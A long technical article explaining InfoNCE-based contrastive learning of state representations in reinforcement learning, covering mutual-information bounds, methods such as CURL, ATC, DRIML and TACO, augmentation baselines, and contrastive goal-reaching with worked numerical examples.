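# Contrastive learning of state representations in reinforcement learning, and the limits of InfoNCE as a mutual-information bound

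## What InfoNCE does with the states of an agent

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the environment is in some state $s$ and the agent picks an action $a$. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ and returns a number, the reward $R(s,a)$. This setup is called a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

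The agent's rule for acting is its policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives a probability to each action in each state. A good policy collects a high return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Two value functions predict this sum. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and the action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. An agent that knew $Q$ for the best possible policy could act optimally by picking the action with the highest value in each state.

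In a small maze, a table can hold $Q$ for every state. A table does not work for camera images, because two frames almost never match pixel for pixel. A single frame also may not reveal the state, since it does not show how fast a ball is moving or whether the agent picked up a key two rooms ago. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes the usual remedies, which are to stack the last few frames or to run a recurrent network over the history. Both make the input even larger. The agent therefore uses an encoder, a network that maps an observation, or a history of them, to a fairly short vector called the representation. The policy and value networks then work on this vector. In the survey's driving example, the vector should keep the positions and speeds of other vehicles and drop the colour of the buildings.

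Training the encoder on rewards sometimes works, but *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) points to a circularity that makes this approach fragile. The learning algorithm needs good representations to make progress, but the representations become good only if the algorithm is already working. Contrastive learning adds a training signal that is available before the first reward arrives. It trains the encoder to recognise which states belong together, for instance because one follows the other.

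### Mutual information

The theory behind this signal comes from information theory. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The sum averages over all pairs of values, and for continuous variables an integral takes its place. The fraction is the density ratio: how much more likely $x$ and $y$ are to occur together than if chance had paired them. For independent variables it is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and so is the mutual information. If $Y$ reveals exactly which of eight equally likely rooms the agent is in, the mutual information between $Y$ and the room is $\log 8$, about 2.08 nats. (Nats go with the natural logarithm; the same quantity is 3 bits.)

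For an agent, $X$ might be the current state and action and $Y$ the state some steps later. *Deep Reinforcement and InfoMax Learning* (Mazoure, Tachet des Combes et al., 2020) uses this pair, on the hypothesis that an agent whose representations predict the future will adapt better to new problems. Nobody can evaluate the formula for camera images, because nobody can write down the probability of an image. But samples are easy to collect. The agent's recorded trajectories contain many pairs that occurred together, and shuffling the trajectories gives pairs that did not.

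### The loss and where it came from

InfoNCE is a loss that needs only such samples. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced it as part of Contrastive Predictive Coding (CPC), a method for speech, images, text and reinforcement learning. Van den Oord and colleagues were dissatisfied with models that predict the future by reconstructing it. An image may hold thousands of bits, while a label that picks one of 1,024 categories holds ten. A model that has to reconstruct every pixel uses most of its capacity on detail that no later task needs. CPC therefore only has to pick out the true future from a set that includes other samples.

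In CPC an encoder turns each observation into a vector $z_t$, and a recurrent network summarises the vectors so far into a context vector $c_t$. To score a candidate for the observation $k$ steps ahead, the model multiplies $c_t$ by a matrix $W_k$, with a separate matrix for each $k$, and takes the inner product of the result with the candidate's encoding.

Stripped of that architecture, the loss is

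$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{f(x,y^+)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f(x,y_j)}}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the anchor, the item to match. The positive $y^+$ is a candidate that belongs with it, drawn from $p(y \mid x)$. The sum runs over all $K$ candidates, which are the positive and $K-1$ negatives drawn from $p(y)$ independently of the anchor. The score function $f$ measures how well two items match, usually by an inner product or cosine similarity of their representations. Exponentiating makes the scores positive, and dividing by the sum turns them into probabilities, so the fraction is the probability that the network assigns to $y^+$. Its negative logarithm is the cross-entropy loss of a classifier with $K$ classes, and the expectation averages over anchors and draws of candidates.

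The negatives take little extra computation. Mazoure and colleagues take a batch of $N$ pairs and, for each anchor, use the partners of the other $N-1$ anchors as negatives, so $K$ is the batch size. The meaning of $N$ varies between papers, which matters when comparing formulas. It is the number of candidates in van den Oord and colleagues' version and the number of negatives in Echchahed and Castro's.

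A small case makes the arithmetic concrete. Take four candidates and suppose that the network scores the positive at 2 and the three negatives at 0. The exponentials are 7.389, 1, 1 and 1, which sum to 10.389. The positive gets a probability of 7.389/10.389 = 0.711, and the loss is $-\log 0.711 = 0.341$ nats. To read this as information, subtract it from $\log K$:

$$\log 4 - 0.341 = 1.386 - 0.341 = 1.045 \text{ nats}$$

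Averaged over many draws, $\log K - \mathcal{L}$ never exceeds the true mutual information. The original derivation of this result used an approximation, but *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) proved it without one. A network that gives all four candidates the same score has a loss of 1.386 and an estimate of zero. A network that identifies the positive with certainty has a loss of zero and an estimate of 1.386 nats, the highest possible estimate with four candidates, however much information the two variables share.

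What does the score become when training succeeds? Suppose someone knew all the true probabilities and had to guess which candidate was the positive. The hypothesis that it is number $i$ has likelihood $p(y_i \mid x)$ times the product of $p(y_l)$ over all the others. Dividing every hypothesis by the product of all the $p(y_l)$ leaves the density ratio $p(y_i \mid x)/p(y_i)$, so the best possible guess gives each candidate a probability proportional to its density ratio. The network's probabilities match that guess when

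$$f^*(x,y) = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)} + b(x)$$

The ideal score is thus the log density ratio plus a term $b(x)$ that depends only on the anchor. Mutual information is the average of this log ratio. The term $b(x)$ can take any value because adding the same number to all of an anchor's scores does not change the probabilities. In the example, scores of 7, 5, 5 and 5 give the same probabilities as 2, 0, 0 and 0. Van den Oord and colleagues note that the form of the ideal score does not depend on the number of negatives.

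The leftover term does not affect comparisons between candidates for a single anchor, but it can distort comparisons across anchors. A designer can choose which input the term depends on. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (2026) uses a backward form of the loss, in which the term depends only on the future state, so an agent comparing several actions for one goal can ignore it.

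### The first test on an agent

The reinforcement-learning experiment was the smallest part of van den Oord and colleagues' paper. They ran batched A2C, a standard agent that trains a policy alongside a value estimate, on five tasks in the 3D environments of DeepMind Lab. The baseline already had a convolutional network to encode each frame and a recurrent network for memory, so they added only linear maps that predict up to 30 steps ahead and a contrastive loss alongside the ordinary one. The agent kept no store of past experience, so the predictions had to adapt as the policy changed.

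After a billion frames the agent did significantly better on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, a game of laser tag against three opponents, the extra loss neither helped nor hurt. The authors suspected that laser tag needs no memory, only reactions, so a summary of the past has little to add. (Mazoure and colleagues later described the result as an improvement on five games. It was four.)

This result was encouraging but narrow. The learning curves come from the tasks the agent trained on, so they measure how fast it learns but not how well it handles anything new.

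The speech experiments in the same paper show that the quality of a representation can depend heavily on the choice of positives, which is a more useful warning for someone building an encoder. A linear classifier on CPC's representation identified 64.6% of speech sounds when the model had learned to predict twelve steps ahead, but only 28.5% when it had learned to predict two. A network with random weights reached 27.6%. The two CPC models used the same loss and differed only in their positives.

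### Where the loss enters an agent

The DeepMind Lab test used InfoNCE as an auxiliary loss. The agent minimises its usual objective plus a weighted contrastive term, and both train the same encoder. Mazoure and colleagues do the same with an agent that predicts the distribution of returns. Later work extends CPC to agents that learn a model of their environment. *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) gives the predictor the sequence of future actions as well, so that it no longer has to predict what the agent will do.

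In pretraining, the encoder learns from recorded or reward-free experience before the policy is trained. One encoder can then serve many tasks, but because the loss does not depend on those tasks, the encoder may merge two states that call for different actions.

Goal-reaching agents can use the score directly to choose actions. The anchor is a state and action, and the positive is a state that the agent reached later in the same trajectory. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that the ideal score then amounts to an action value for reaching that later state. Their main version trains with a two-way classification loss, and they also derive one with InfoNCE. Work on mutual information calls the score function a "critic", which is also the reinforcement learning term for a value network, and in this method the score function is both. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks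 for Self-Supervised RL*, deepened the method's networks to as many as 1,024 layers and improved performance between 2 and 50 times on simulated locomotion and manipulation.

The loss can also produce a reward. A skill is a policy conditioned on a fixed code, which yields one consistent way of behaving, such as walking north. *Can a MISL Fly?* (2024) trains a representation to match each transition (a state and its successor) with the code the policy was using. It then drops the part of the objective that involves negatives and uses the rest as the agent's reward. The agent needs no outside reward to learn behaviours that an observer could tell apart.

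Finally, InfoNCE trains task encoders, which compress an agent's recent experience into a context embedding, a vector the policy uses to identify its current task. *Skill-aware Mutual Information Optimisation for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Dunion and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that tries to push a cube across a table, finds that it will not slide, and should infer high friction and lift the cube instead. Positives typically come from the same task and negatives from other tasks.

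An inaccurate score matters more for a goal-reaching agent, which acts on the score at every step, than for an auxiliary or pretraining loss, where only the encoder is used afterward.

### Four ways for the world to change

Most of these methods are meant to improve generalisation as well as speed up learning. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines generalisation in terms of contexts. A context, such as a seed, a friction coefficient or a colour scheme, stays fixed within an episode and varies between episodes. The agent trains on one set of contexts and is tested on another, and the test is "zero-shot" if the agent gets no further training there. The test is comparatively mild when both sets come from the same distribution, as in the Procgen games, where agents train on 200 generated levels and are tested on the generator's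 full range. Out-of-distribution generalisation means good performance under conditions absent from training, and four kinds of shift matter for state encoders.

The first is appearance, where the underlying state is the same but looks different because the background, colours or camera angle have changed. Ideally, the encoder's output would not change.

When the dynamics shift, such as when the table becomes rougher or the cube heavier, the same action has different consequences. A single image may not show the change, so the agent has to infer it from the results of its actions.

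Goals can also change between training and test. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the term task generalisation when only the reward function differs. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) studies a special case, in which agents train on nearby goals and must then reach distant ones.

The fourth shift, in the policy that collected the data, is the easiest to overlook because the environment need not change. *Towards an Information Theoretic Framework of Context-Based Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a simulated four-legged robot whose task is to run in a given direction. In training, the task encoder receives experience from policies that had learned the same task it must identify. In the test, the experience may come from a policy that had learned to run in a different direction.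 An encoder that learned to identify the task by where the robot went, rather than by which movements earned reward, will then identify the wrong task.

Benchmarks cover these shifts unevenly. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 29 vary appearance and 19 vary dynamics, but only one varies dynamics alone. Well over half change several things at once, so it is hard to tell which changes an encoder is robust to.

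InfoNCE has drawn its sharpest criticism over generalisation. Yu and colleagues argue that with a finite number of candidates the loss is only a loose lower bound on mutual information, and that encoders trained on it therefore yield poorer embeddings and generalise less well to unseen tasks. Two years earlier, *Decomposed Mutual Information Optimization for Generalized Context in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had already argued that the bound is loose, calculating that a tight bound on $I$ nats takes at least $e^{I}$ samples, a number that climbs steeply as more features of the environment vary together.

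## Choosing pairs by time and by altered views of one state

Training an encoder with InfoNCE requires choosing which items to treat as positive pairs. For agents that learn from images, Echchahed and Castro sort the usual choices into two groups. The positive is either an altered copy of the anchor, such as a different crop of the same image, or an observation from a nearby moment. The two choices teach the encoder different things, and the case for using altered copies is weaker than it looked in 2020.

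### Two crops of one observation

*CURL* (Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel, 2020) is the best-known version of the first recipe. The agent's input is a stack of consecutive frames, three for simulated robots and four for Atari games. At each training step, the agent draws a batch of stacks from its replay buffer, the store of its past experience. For the robot tasks, it takes two random 84-by-84-pixel crops of each 100-by-100 stack, cutting all frames in a crop at the same position. The first crop is the anchor, the second is its positive, and the second crops of all the other stacks are the negatives. The batch size for robots is 512, so $K$ is 512.

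The score is $q^\top W k$, where $q$ encodes the anchor, $k$ encodes a candidate, and $W$ is a matrix that the network learns. The candidates do not go through the main encoder. They go through a momentum encoder, a second copy whose weights $\bar\theta$ trail behind the main weights $\theta$:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow m\,\bar\theta + (1-m)\,\theta$$

The robot tasks use $m = 0.95$, so each update moves the copy 5% of the way towards the main encoder. Gradients do not flow into the copy, so the anchor has a slowly moving target to match. The momentum encoder worked better than using the main encoder for both sides, though Srinivas and colleagues compared the two designs on only one task.

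CURL adds this loss to an ordinary agent. For robots, that agent is SAC (Soft Actor-Critic), which trains a policy and two value networks and favours policies that keep some randomness. The two losses have equal weight, and both send gradients into the encoder. The policy and value networks also train on the cropped images, which turned out to matter a great deal.

The encoder has to represent something that both crops show and the other stacks in the batch do not. The two crops can be offset by at most 16 pixels in each direction, so they always share a region of at least 68 by 68 pixels, about two thirds of each crop. Training therefore pushes the encoder to ignore the exact crop position, which differs between anchor and positive, but not to ignore irrelevant detail inside the shared region. A flickering television in the background would make the matching easier, because its momentary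 pattern would appear in both crops and in no other stack.

The pairs contain information about speed only because each crop covers a whole stack of frames. When Srinivas and colleagues applied the contrastive loss to single frames, performance fell in most environments. The exceptions were a reaching task and a ball-catching task, which they thought needed little information about motion.

In the original experiments on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks with scores up to 1,000, CURL's median score after 100,000 steps was 1.9 times that of Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its world. After 500,000 steps, CURL's median matched that of an SAC agent that received the true physical state instead of images. The gains on 26 Atari games were smaller. CURL beat its base agent on 18 of them according to the paper's table (19 according to the text), and the median score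 rose from 16.1% to 17.5% of human performance.

In the most striking comparison, CURL scored 902 on the walking task after 500,000 steps, while SAC trained on plain images scored 42. But CURL added both the contrastive loss and the crops, so this comparison does not show how much each contributed to the difference.

### Observations a few steps apart

Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, used time instead. In their method, Spatiotemporal Deep InfoMax (ST-DIM), the anchor is a frame, the positive is the next frame, and the negatives are frames from other pairs in the batch. ST-DIM uses neither crops nor a momentum encoder. Its distinctive step is to break one large comparison into many small ones. An intermediate layer of the encoder supplies a vector $\phi_{m,n}$ for each patch of the screen, where a patch covers a sixteenth of the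 image. One loss matches the whole frame at time $t$ with every patch at $t+1$:

$$g_{m,n}(x_t, x_{t+1}) = \phi(x_t)^\top W_g\, \phi_{m,n}(x_{t+1})$$

A second loss matches each patch with the same patch one step later. Anand and colleagues chose this design because bounds on mutual information become loose when the true value is large. A patch shares less information with its successor than a whole screen does, so the bound for each patch is less prone to this looseness. Using patches also keeps the encoder from solving the whole task with one conspicuous object, because it must match each part of the screen separately.

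Anand and colleagues froze the encoder and trained linear classifiers to read the game's internal variables, such as the position of the ball, from its output. On frames from random play in Breakout, ST-DIM reached an F1 score of 0.88 (1 is perfect), against 0.74 for CPC and 0.51 for an untrained network. In Berzerk, CPC was slightly ahead, 0.56 to 0.53. Pairs in time can thus make a game's state easy to read from the encoder's output, but Anand and colleagues did not train an agent on that output, so whether an agent would learn faster from it remains open.

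Stooke, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning*, took that question up. Their method, Augmented Temporal Contrast (ATC), combines both recipes. The anchor is an observation $o_t$ and the positive is $o_{t+k}$ from the same trajectory, each shifted at random by a few pixels. The positives of the other anchors in the batch are the negatives. The encoder and a linear layer compress the anchor to a short code $c_t$, and a small network $h$ then moves this code forward in time:

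$$p_t = c_t + h(c_t), \qquad f(o_t, o_{t+k}) = p_t^\top W\, \bar c_{t+k}$$

The bar marks the output of a momentum encoder. The predictor $h$ lets the encoder give the two moments different vectors, as long as $h$ can predict the second vector from the first.

CURL's encoder learned from both the contrastive loss and the reinforcement learning loss, while ATC's encoder learns from the contrastive loss alone and the policy trains on the encoder's output. Srinivas and colleagues had tried the same separation with crops, which worked in most of their environments but fell well short on cheetah, a running robot. Agents trained with ATC matched or beat ordinary training in all six control environments, although cheetah needed twice as many encoder updates.

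Training the encoder separately helped most where rewards were rare. In a laser-tag game in DeepMind Lab, an agent that acts at random often sees opponents but seldom tags one. The agent that learned only from reward stayed at an average score of zero, while ATC learned to represent the opponents anyway. In a maze where the goal rarely came into view, plain ATC did slightly worse than ordinary training, but it did better once Stooke and colleagues sampled observations near rewards more often. Results were weaker on Atari, where training the encoder separately was as good as ordinary training in five of eight games but clearly worse in Breakout and Space Invaders.

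They also compared the two ways of choosing pairs directly, by training encoders on the same recordings of partly trained agents, freezing them, and training new agents on top. ATC matched or beat CURL's loss, which takes the anchor and positive from the same observation, in all four control tasks. It was also the only method in the comparison that matched or beat ordinary training in every task. This favours choosing pairs separated in time when the encoder will stay fixed while the agent learns.

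### What the time gap selects

The gap $k$ affects which parts of the state are worth encoding. For example, a state might consist of two independent bits, a fast one that flips with probability 0.1 at each step and a slow one that flips with probability 0.01. The table gives the mutual information between each bit's value now and its value $k$ steps later.

| Gap | Fast bit | Slow bit |
|---|---|---|
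| 1 step | 0.37 nats | 0.64 nats |
| 5 steps | 0.05 nats | 0.50 nats |

At a gap of one step, an encoder benefits from representing either bit. At a gap of five, the fast bit is almost worthless, and an encoder with little capacity will drop it. This is fine if the fast bit is noise, but bad if it records whether a gripper is touching the cup. Very short gaps are also a problem, because neighbouring frames look so alike that superficial details are enough to match them. CPC's speech results, which were much better at twelve steps than at two, fit this pattern. Positives drawn from the far future turn the score into a value function for reaching goals, which is a different use of the loss.

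Mazoure and colleagues tested what information an encoder keeps and discards when it is trained on pairs of frames from different times. They used a grid of random pixels containing one patch where each pixel depended on its neighbours a moment earlier. The score was high inside the patch and low in the noise around it. Such noise is useless for matching two different frames, although it helps to match two crops of one frame.

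In a simplified Ms. Pac-Man, only one of the four ghosts was deadly at a time, and which one changed every 5,000 episodes. An agent that learned only from reward ignored the harmless ghosts and had to start again after each change. The agent with the contrastive loss adapted faster each time because it had encoded all four ghosts, whose movements were largely predictable. When the ghosts moved at random, the contrastive loss fell more slowly and the encoder eventually ignored their moves.

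Choosing pairs by time therefore favours predictable features, whether or not they matter for reward. This helped in the ghost experiment because the reward later came to depend on ghosts that had been irrelevant. A predictable distractor, such as a clock in the corner of the screen, would also take up capacity in the representation, without ever becoming useful.

No single gap suits every task. When Mazoure and colleagues tuned the gap on the 16 Procgen games, five steps worked best in eight games and one step in the other eight. For a version of their method that ignores actions, going from one step to five raised the return in Fruitbot from 0.71 to 5.43 and lowered it in Leaper from 5.40 to 3.52. *On the Importance of Feature Decorrelation for Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2023) follows Stooke and colleagues in setting ATC's gap to three steps, and *Investigating Pre-Training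 Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also uses three. These are agent steps, so if the agent repeats each action four times, as is common in Atari, a gap of three covers twelve game frames.

Mazoure and colleagues also let the agent set the gap. The method learns how predictable each action is from the previous one. It then walks forward from the anchor along the trajectory and takes the positive from where the walk ends. At each step, the walk is more likely to continue if the next action was expected, so long runs of expected actions give long gaps. In two of the games, Bigfish and Plunder, the gap shrank to about one step during training.

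### Adding the actions

ST-DIM and ATC ignore what the agent did between the two observations, so the future they predict depends partly on the policy that collected the data. Ignoring actions can also keep the encoder from learning features that depend on them. You, Arenz and colleagues (2022) object in *Integrating Contrastive Learning with Dynamic Models for Reinforcement Learning from Images* that ST-DIM's predictions are specific to the actions in its training set. Their method includes the action in the anchor and is trained so that two crops of one state predict the same next state.

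Mazoure and colleagues' method, Deep Reinforcement and InfoMax Learning (DRIML), makes the anchor a state together with the first action taken from it. The positive is the state $k$ steps later, and the negatives again come from the rest of the batch. Small networks map the state and action to one vector and each candidate to another, and the score is their inner product. DRIML has no momentum encoder. Its loss joins that of the base agent, C51:

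$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \sum_{M,N} \lambda_{NM}\, \mathcal{L}^{NM}_{\text{InfoNCE}}$$

Here $N$ and $M$ stand for patches or whole frames, so DRIML can make the same comparisons as ST-DIM. On Procgen it compared only whole frames, with a weight of 1.

Mazoure and colleagues trained each agent on 500 levels of every Procgen game for 50 million frames. On a scale where C51 alone scores 1.0, DRIML scored 1.48 with a fixed gap and 1.9 with an adaptive gap. DRIML without actions (0.59), CURL (0.52) and CPC (0.23) all did worse than C51 with no auxiliary loss.

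Despite the averages, C51 alone earned higher returns than the adaptive version in four of the 16 games, including Coinrun, where it scored 29.7 against 22.9. Mazoure and colleagues also chose the fixed gap, and whether to alter the images, separately for each game. Most importantly, the returns come from the levels the agents trained on, so they are evidence of better learning but not of generalisation to new levels.

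*TACO* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) includes the whole sequence of actions in the anchor. It encodes the state as $z_t$ and each action as $u_t$, then maps $(z_t, u_t, \ldots, u_{t+k-1})$ to one vector and the later state $z_{t+k}$ to another, where $k$ is one or three. The negatives are the later states from the rest of the batch, and TACO scores each pair with a learned matrix. It adds CURL's loss and a loss for predicting the reward over the same $k$ steps, weights the three losses equally, and trains them alongside DrQ-v2, an agent that already learns from randomly shifted images.

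They also prove that if the mutual information between the anchor's representation and that of the later state is at its maximum, then two state-action pairs with the same representation have the same optimal action value. The theorem assumes that training has reached this maximum, which a low InfoNCE loss does not establish.

The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. On nine hard tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, TACO averaged 560 after a million steps and DrQ-v2 averaged 401, a gain of 40%. TACO scored higher on every task, but about half of the total gain came from two: turning an object with a finger (632 against 220) and a precise reaching task (883 against 572). When Zheng and colleagues removed the learned action encoding on four tasks, the loss still improved on DrQ-v2 by 18% and 51% on two of them and made little difference on the other two. Restoring the encoding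 added 12% to 70%. DrQ-v2 also shifts its images, so altering the images cannot by itself explain TACO's gain, as it might explain CURL's.

### Where CURL's gains came from

Soon after CURL appeared, two methods dropped the contrastive loss and kept the altered images. RAD (Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data) trains an agent directly on randomly cropped or shifted images. DrQ (Data-regularized Q) averages the action value over two altered copies of each image. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledged in an appendix that both did better than CURL.

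Li, Shang and colleagues (2022), in *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*, compared 19 auxiliary losses, some single and some combined by hand, by adding each to the same SAC agent. They used the same random crops throughout and trained each version for 100,000 steps with ten random seeds. The key baseline was SAC with CURL's crops and no auxiliary loss. The last row of the table shows how many standard deviations each method scored above the average of all the methods, summed over the six tasks.

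| Task | SAC, plain images | SAC with crops | CURL | RAD | DrQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup | 71 | 541 | 730 | 880 | 915 |
| Cartpole | 225 | 563 | 472 | 786 | 692 |
| Cheetah | 121 | 172 | 215 | 388 | 360 |
| Finger | 239 | 725 | 718 | 910 | 936 |
| Reacher | 205 | 654 | 570 | 509 | 714 |
| Walker | 100 | 422 | 443 | 522 | 524 |
| Relative score | −8.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 5.3 | 6.0 |

CURL's scores here are close to the original ones, which confirms the original measurements, but the baseline has changed. Crops alone account for nearly all of the increase from −8.9 to 1.1. Adding the contrastive loss to them raised scores on three tasks and lowered them on three others.

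Details of the augmentation mattered far more. RAD differs from SAC with crops only in how it alters the images, yet scores more than four points better. Cropping from images of 88 pixels instead of 100, which reduces the largest shift from 16 pixels to 4, raised the cheetah score from 172 to 355 but cut the walker score from 422 to 192.

Li and colleagues then tested whether a mixture of losses would do better. They ran an evolutionary search on cheetah for 15 generations, adjusting the weights of six losses and the strength of the crops. The search set CURL's weight to zero. Two later searches, on a scale that did not allow zero, gave CURL weights of about 0.0005 and 0.005. The best mixture scored 5.5, just above RAD and below DrQ, and relied mostly on a loss that predicts the action and reward between two successive states.

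The contrastive loss has an effect of its own. In one test, Srinivas and colleagues used crops only in that loss and trained SAC on unaltered images. After 500,000 steps, the agent still scored twice as high on average as plain SAC. The most likely explanation is that crops give the encoder much the same tolerance to small shifts whichever loss uses them, so the contrastive loss adds little once the agent's own loss includes them.

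This conclusion has limits. On seven Atari games, altering the images made the agent perform worse, CURL also did worse than the plain agent, and a loss that reconstructs the image did best. On a real robot arm, SAC with crops beat CURL, the evolved mixture and even DrQ. The most important limit for a designer is that Li and colleagues did not test InfoNCE with pairs chosen by time. Some of their losses predicted the next state's representation and did badly, but these used regression without negatives. TACO's gain over DrQ-v2 is better evidence on that question, and it suggests that such pairs help.

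Later work on robots suggests that contrastive losses can still help when a policy is already trained on altered images. *RoboAug* (2026) combines generated backgrounds with a loss that contrasts regions of the image. Together they reached a success rate of 0.68, compared with 0.55 and 0.33 for the two parts alone. In another test, adding the loss to a policy that already used augmentation raised success on a difficult task from 0.68 to 0.80. These results don't overturn Li and colleagues' result for online reinforcement learning, because the loss differs from CURL's and the policies include ACT, which imitates demonstrations instead of learning from reward.

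*Contrastive Representation Regularization for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) applies contrastive learning to large models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. It creates the altered view of a state by blanking out one camera's features inside the network, which avoids a second pass through the large model. *rQdia* (2025) instead uses altered images to regularise the agent's action values, without a contrastive loss.

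### Which recipe to use

When rewards are frequent and there is only one task, a good starting point is to train on altered images without an auxiliary loss and tune how strongly the images are altered. An auxiliary loss has to beat that baseline, because beating an agent trained on plain images proves very little. In games like Atari, an agent trained without augmentation also belongs in the comparison.

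Pairs of crops are reasonable when there is no reward yet, or when the data are separate images with no order in time. Srinivas and colleagues recommend CURL mainly for learning without rewards. Cropping whole stacks makes sense if speed matters. The crops are worth checking, because they can cut away small objects near the edge or hide an absolute position that the policy needs.

Pairs in time are the better first choice for recorded trajectories when rewards are rare or when one frozen encoder has to serve several tasks. Stooke and colleagues trained a single encoder on four control environments, and agents used it successfully in others that were not in its training data. Gaps of one, three and five steps are a sensible first range. The agent's return is the better basis for choosing among them, because losses at different gaps come from different prediction problems and are not directly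 comparable. If important objects seldom appear, it helps to sample the moments around them more often. Anything that stays constant within an episode, such as a colour scheme, can be enough to identify the positive unless some negatives come from the same episode.

The actions are worth including if the recordings contain them, especially when the policy will change during training or when control depends on fine differences between movements. DRIML's drop from 1.48 to 0.59 without them is the strongest argument for this. TACO's design, added to an agent that already trains on altered images, is the natural choice for continuous control. A fair test of TACO would also run that agent with the reward-prediction loss alone, because reward prediction was among the best single losses in Li and colleagues' comparison.

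## Using the contrastive score to reach goals

CURL, ATC and TACO train an encoder and use separate value networks to choose actions. Eysenbach and colleagues' goal-reaching method uses the contrastive score itself as the action value. Its policy $\pi(a \mid s,g)$ takes as input the current state $s$ and a goal state $g$, such as an image of a block in the right bin.

### From matching to value

The anchor is a state together with the action the agent took there. The method draws a delay $t$ from the geometric distribution $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{t-1}$ and uses the state $t$ steps later in the same trajectory as the positive. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the usual setting, the average delay is 100 steps. The negatives are the future states of the other anchors in the batch, which nearly always come from other trajectories. One network encodes the state and action, another encodes the candidate state,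 and the score is the inner product of the two vectors.

Because the delay is random, the distribution of positives averages over all future moments:

$$p^\pi(g \mid s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,P(s_t = g \mid s_0 = s,\, a_0 = a)$$

This discounted probability of reaching $g$ is also an action value. Suppose that at each step the agent earns a reward of $1-\gamma$ times the probability that the next state is $g$. The expected reward $k$ steps from now is then $(1-\gamma)P(s_{k+1}=g)$. Multiplying by $\gamma^k$ and summing over $k$ gives the same sum as above, so $Q_g(s,a) = p^\pi(g \mid s,a)$. Nobody has to design a reward or a measure of distance to the goal.

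The ideal contrastive score is the log density ratio, which here becomes

$$f^*(s,a,g) = \log\frac{p^\pi(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)} = \log Q_g(s,a) - \log p(g)$$

where $p(g)$ is the goal's overall frequency among the candidates. That frequency is the same for every action, and the logarithm preserves order, so for a fixed goal the action with the highest score is also the action with the highest value. The agent trains its policy network to output high-scoring actions. In Eysenbach and colleagues' tests this worked best when the goals for policy training were random states from the replay buffer. Goals taken from the same trajectory's future did consistently worse, perhaps because they are too easy.

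### A worked choice between two actions

A robot at a fork must reach its charging dock. If it goes left, it passes the dock in exactly three steps with probability 0.8 and otherwise never passes it. If it goes right, it is certain to pass the dock after ten steps. The dock makes up 2% of all candidate states, and $\gamma$ is 0.9.

| Action | Discounted probability | Density ratio | Ideal score |
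|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.065 | 3.24 | 1.18 |
| Right | 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 0.039 | 1.94 | 0.66 |

The agent chooses left because its speed outweighs the risk. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted probabilities would be 0.0078 for left and 0.0091 for right, so the agent would choose right. The discount factor therefore sets both how far ahead the positives lie and how much the agent will risk to save time.

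If the dock were ten times rarer, both scores would rise by $\log 10$, or 2.30, and the gap between them would stay at 0.51. Scores for different goals are therefore not comparable, since a high score may only mean that the goal is rare.

InfoNCE scores need a correction before they can rank actions, because the ideal score contains an extra term that depends on the anchor, which here includes the action. Adding 1 to all of the scores for going right changes none of the probabilities in the loss, yet it raises the score for right to 1.66, above the score for left. Eysenbach and colleagues' main version avoids the problem because its two-way loss classifies each pair separately, so such a shift would raise the loss. For the InfoNCE version, they add a small penalty on the squared logarithm of the summed exponentiated scores. Density ratios average 1 over randomly drawn states, so this sum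 should be about the same for every anchor, and the penalty pushes the extra term towards the same value for all of them. The backward form of the loss also solves the problem, but an InfoNCE implementation with neither fix can reach a good loss and still choose bad actions.

### What the theory leaves out

The agent gathers its data while pursuing many goals, and the positives are drawn from all of that data. The score therefore estimates how likely the agent is to reach $g$ if it keeps behaving as it does on average, rather than heading for $g$. In the example, going right might get a low score only because the robot was usually heading somewhere else when it went right.

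Eysenbach and colleagues prove that each round of training nevertheless improves the policy, up to a small error. Their proof assumes finitely many states and actions and an ideal score. It also assumes a filter that discards training examples whose trajectory would have had a very different probability if the agent had been pursuing the state it reached. The filter can hurt performance in practice, so the main experiments omit it, and the guarantee therefore does not cover the method people use.

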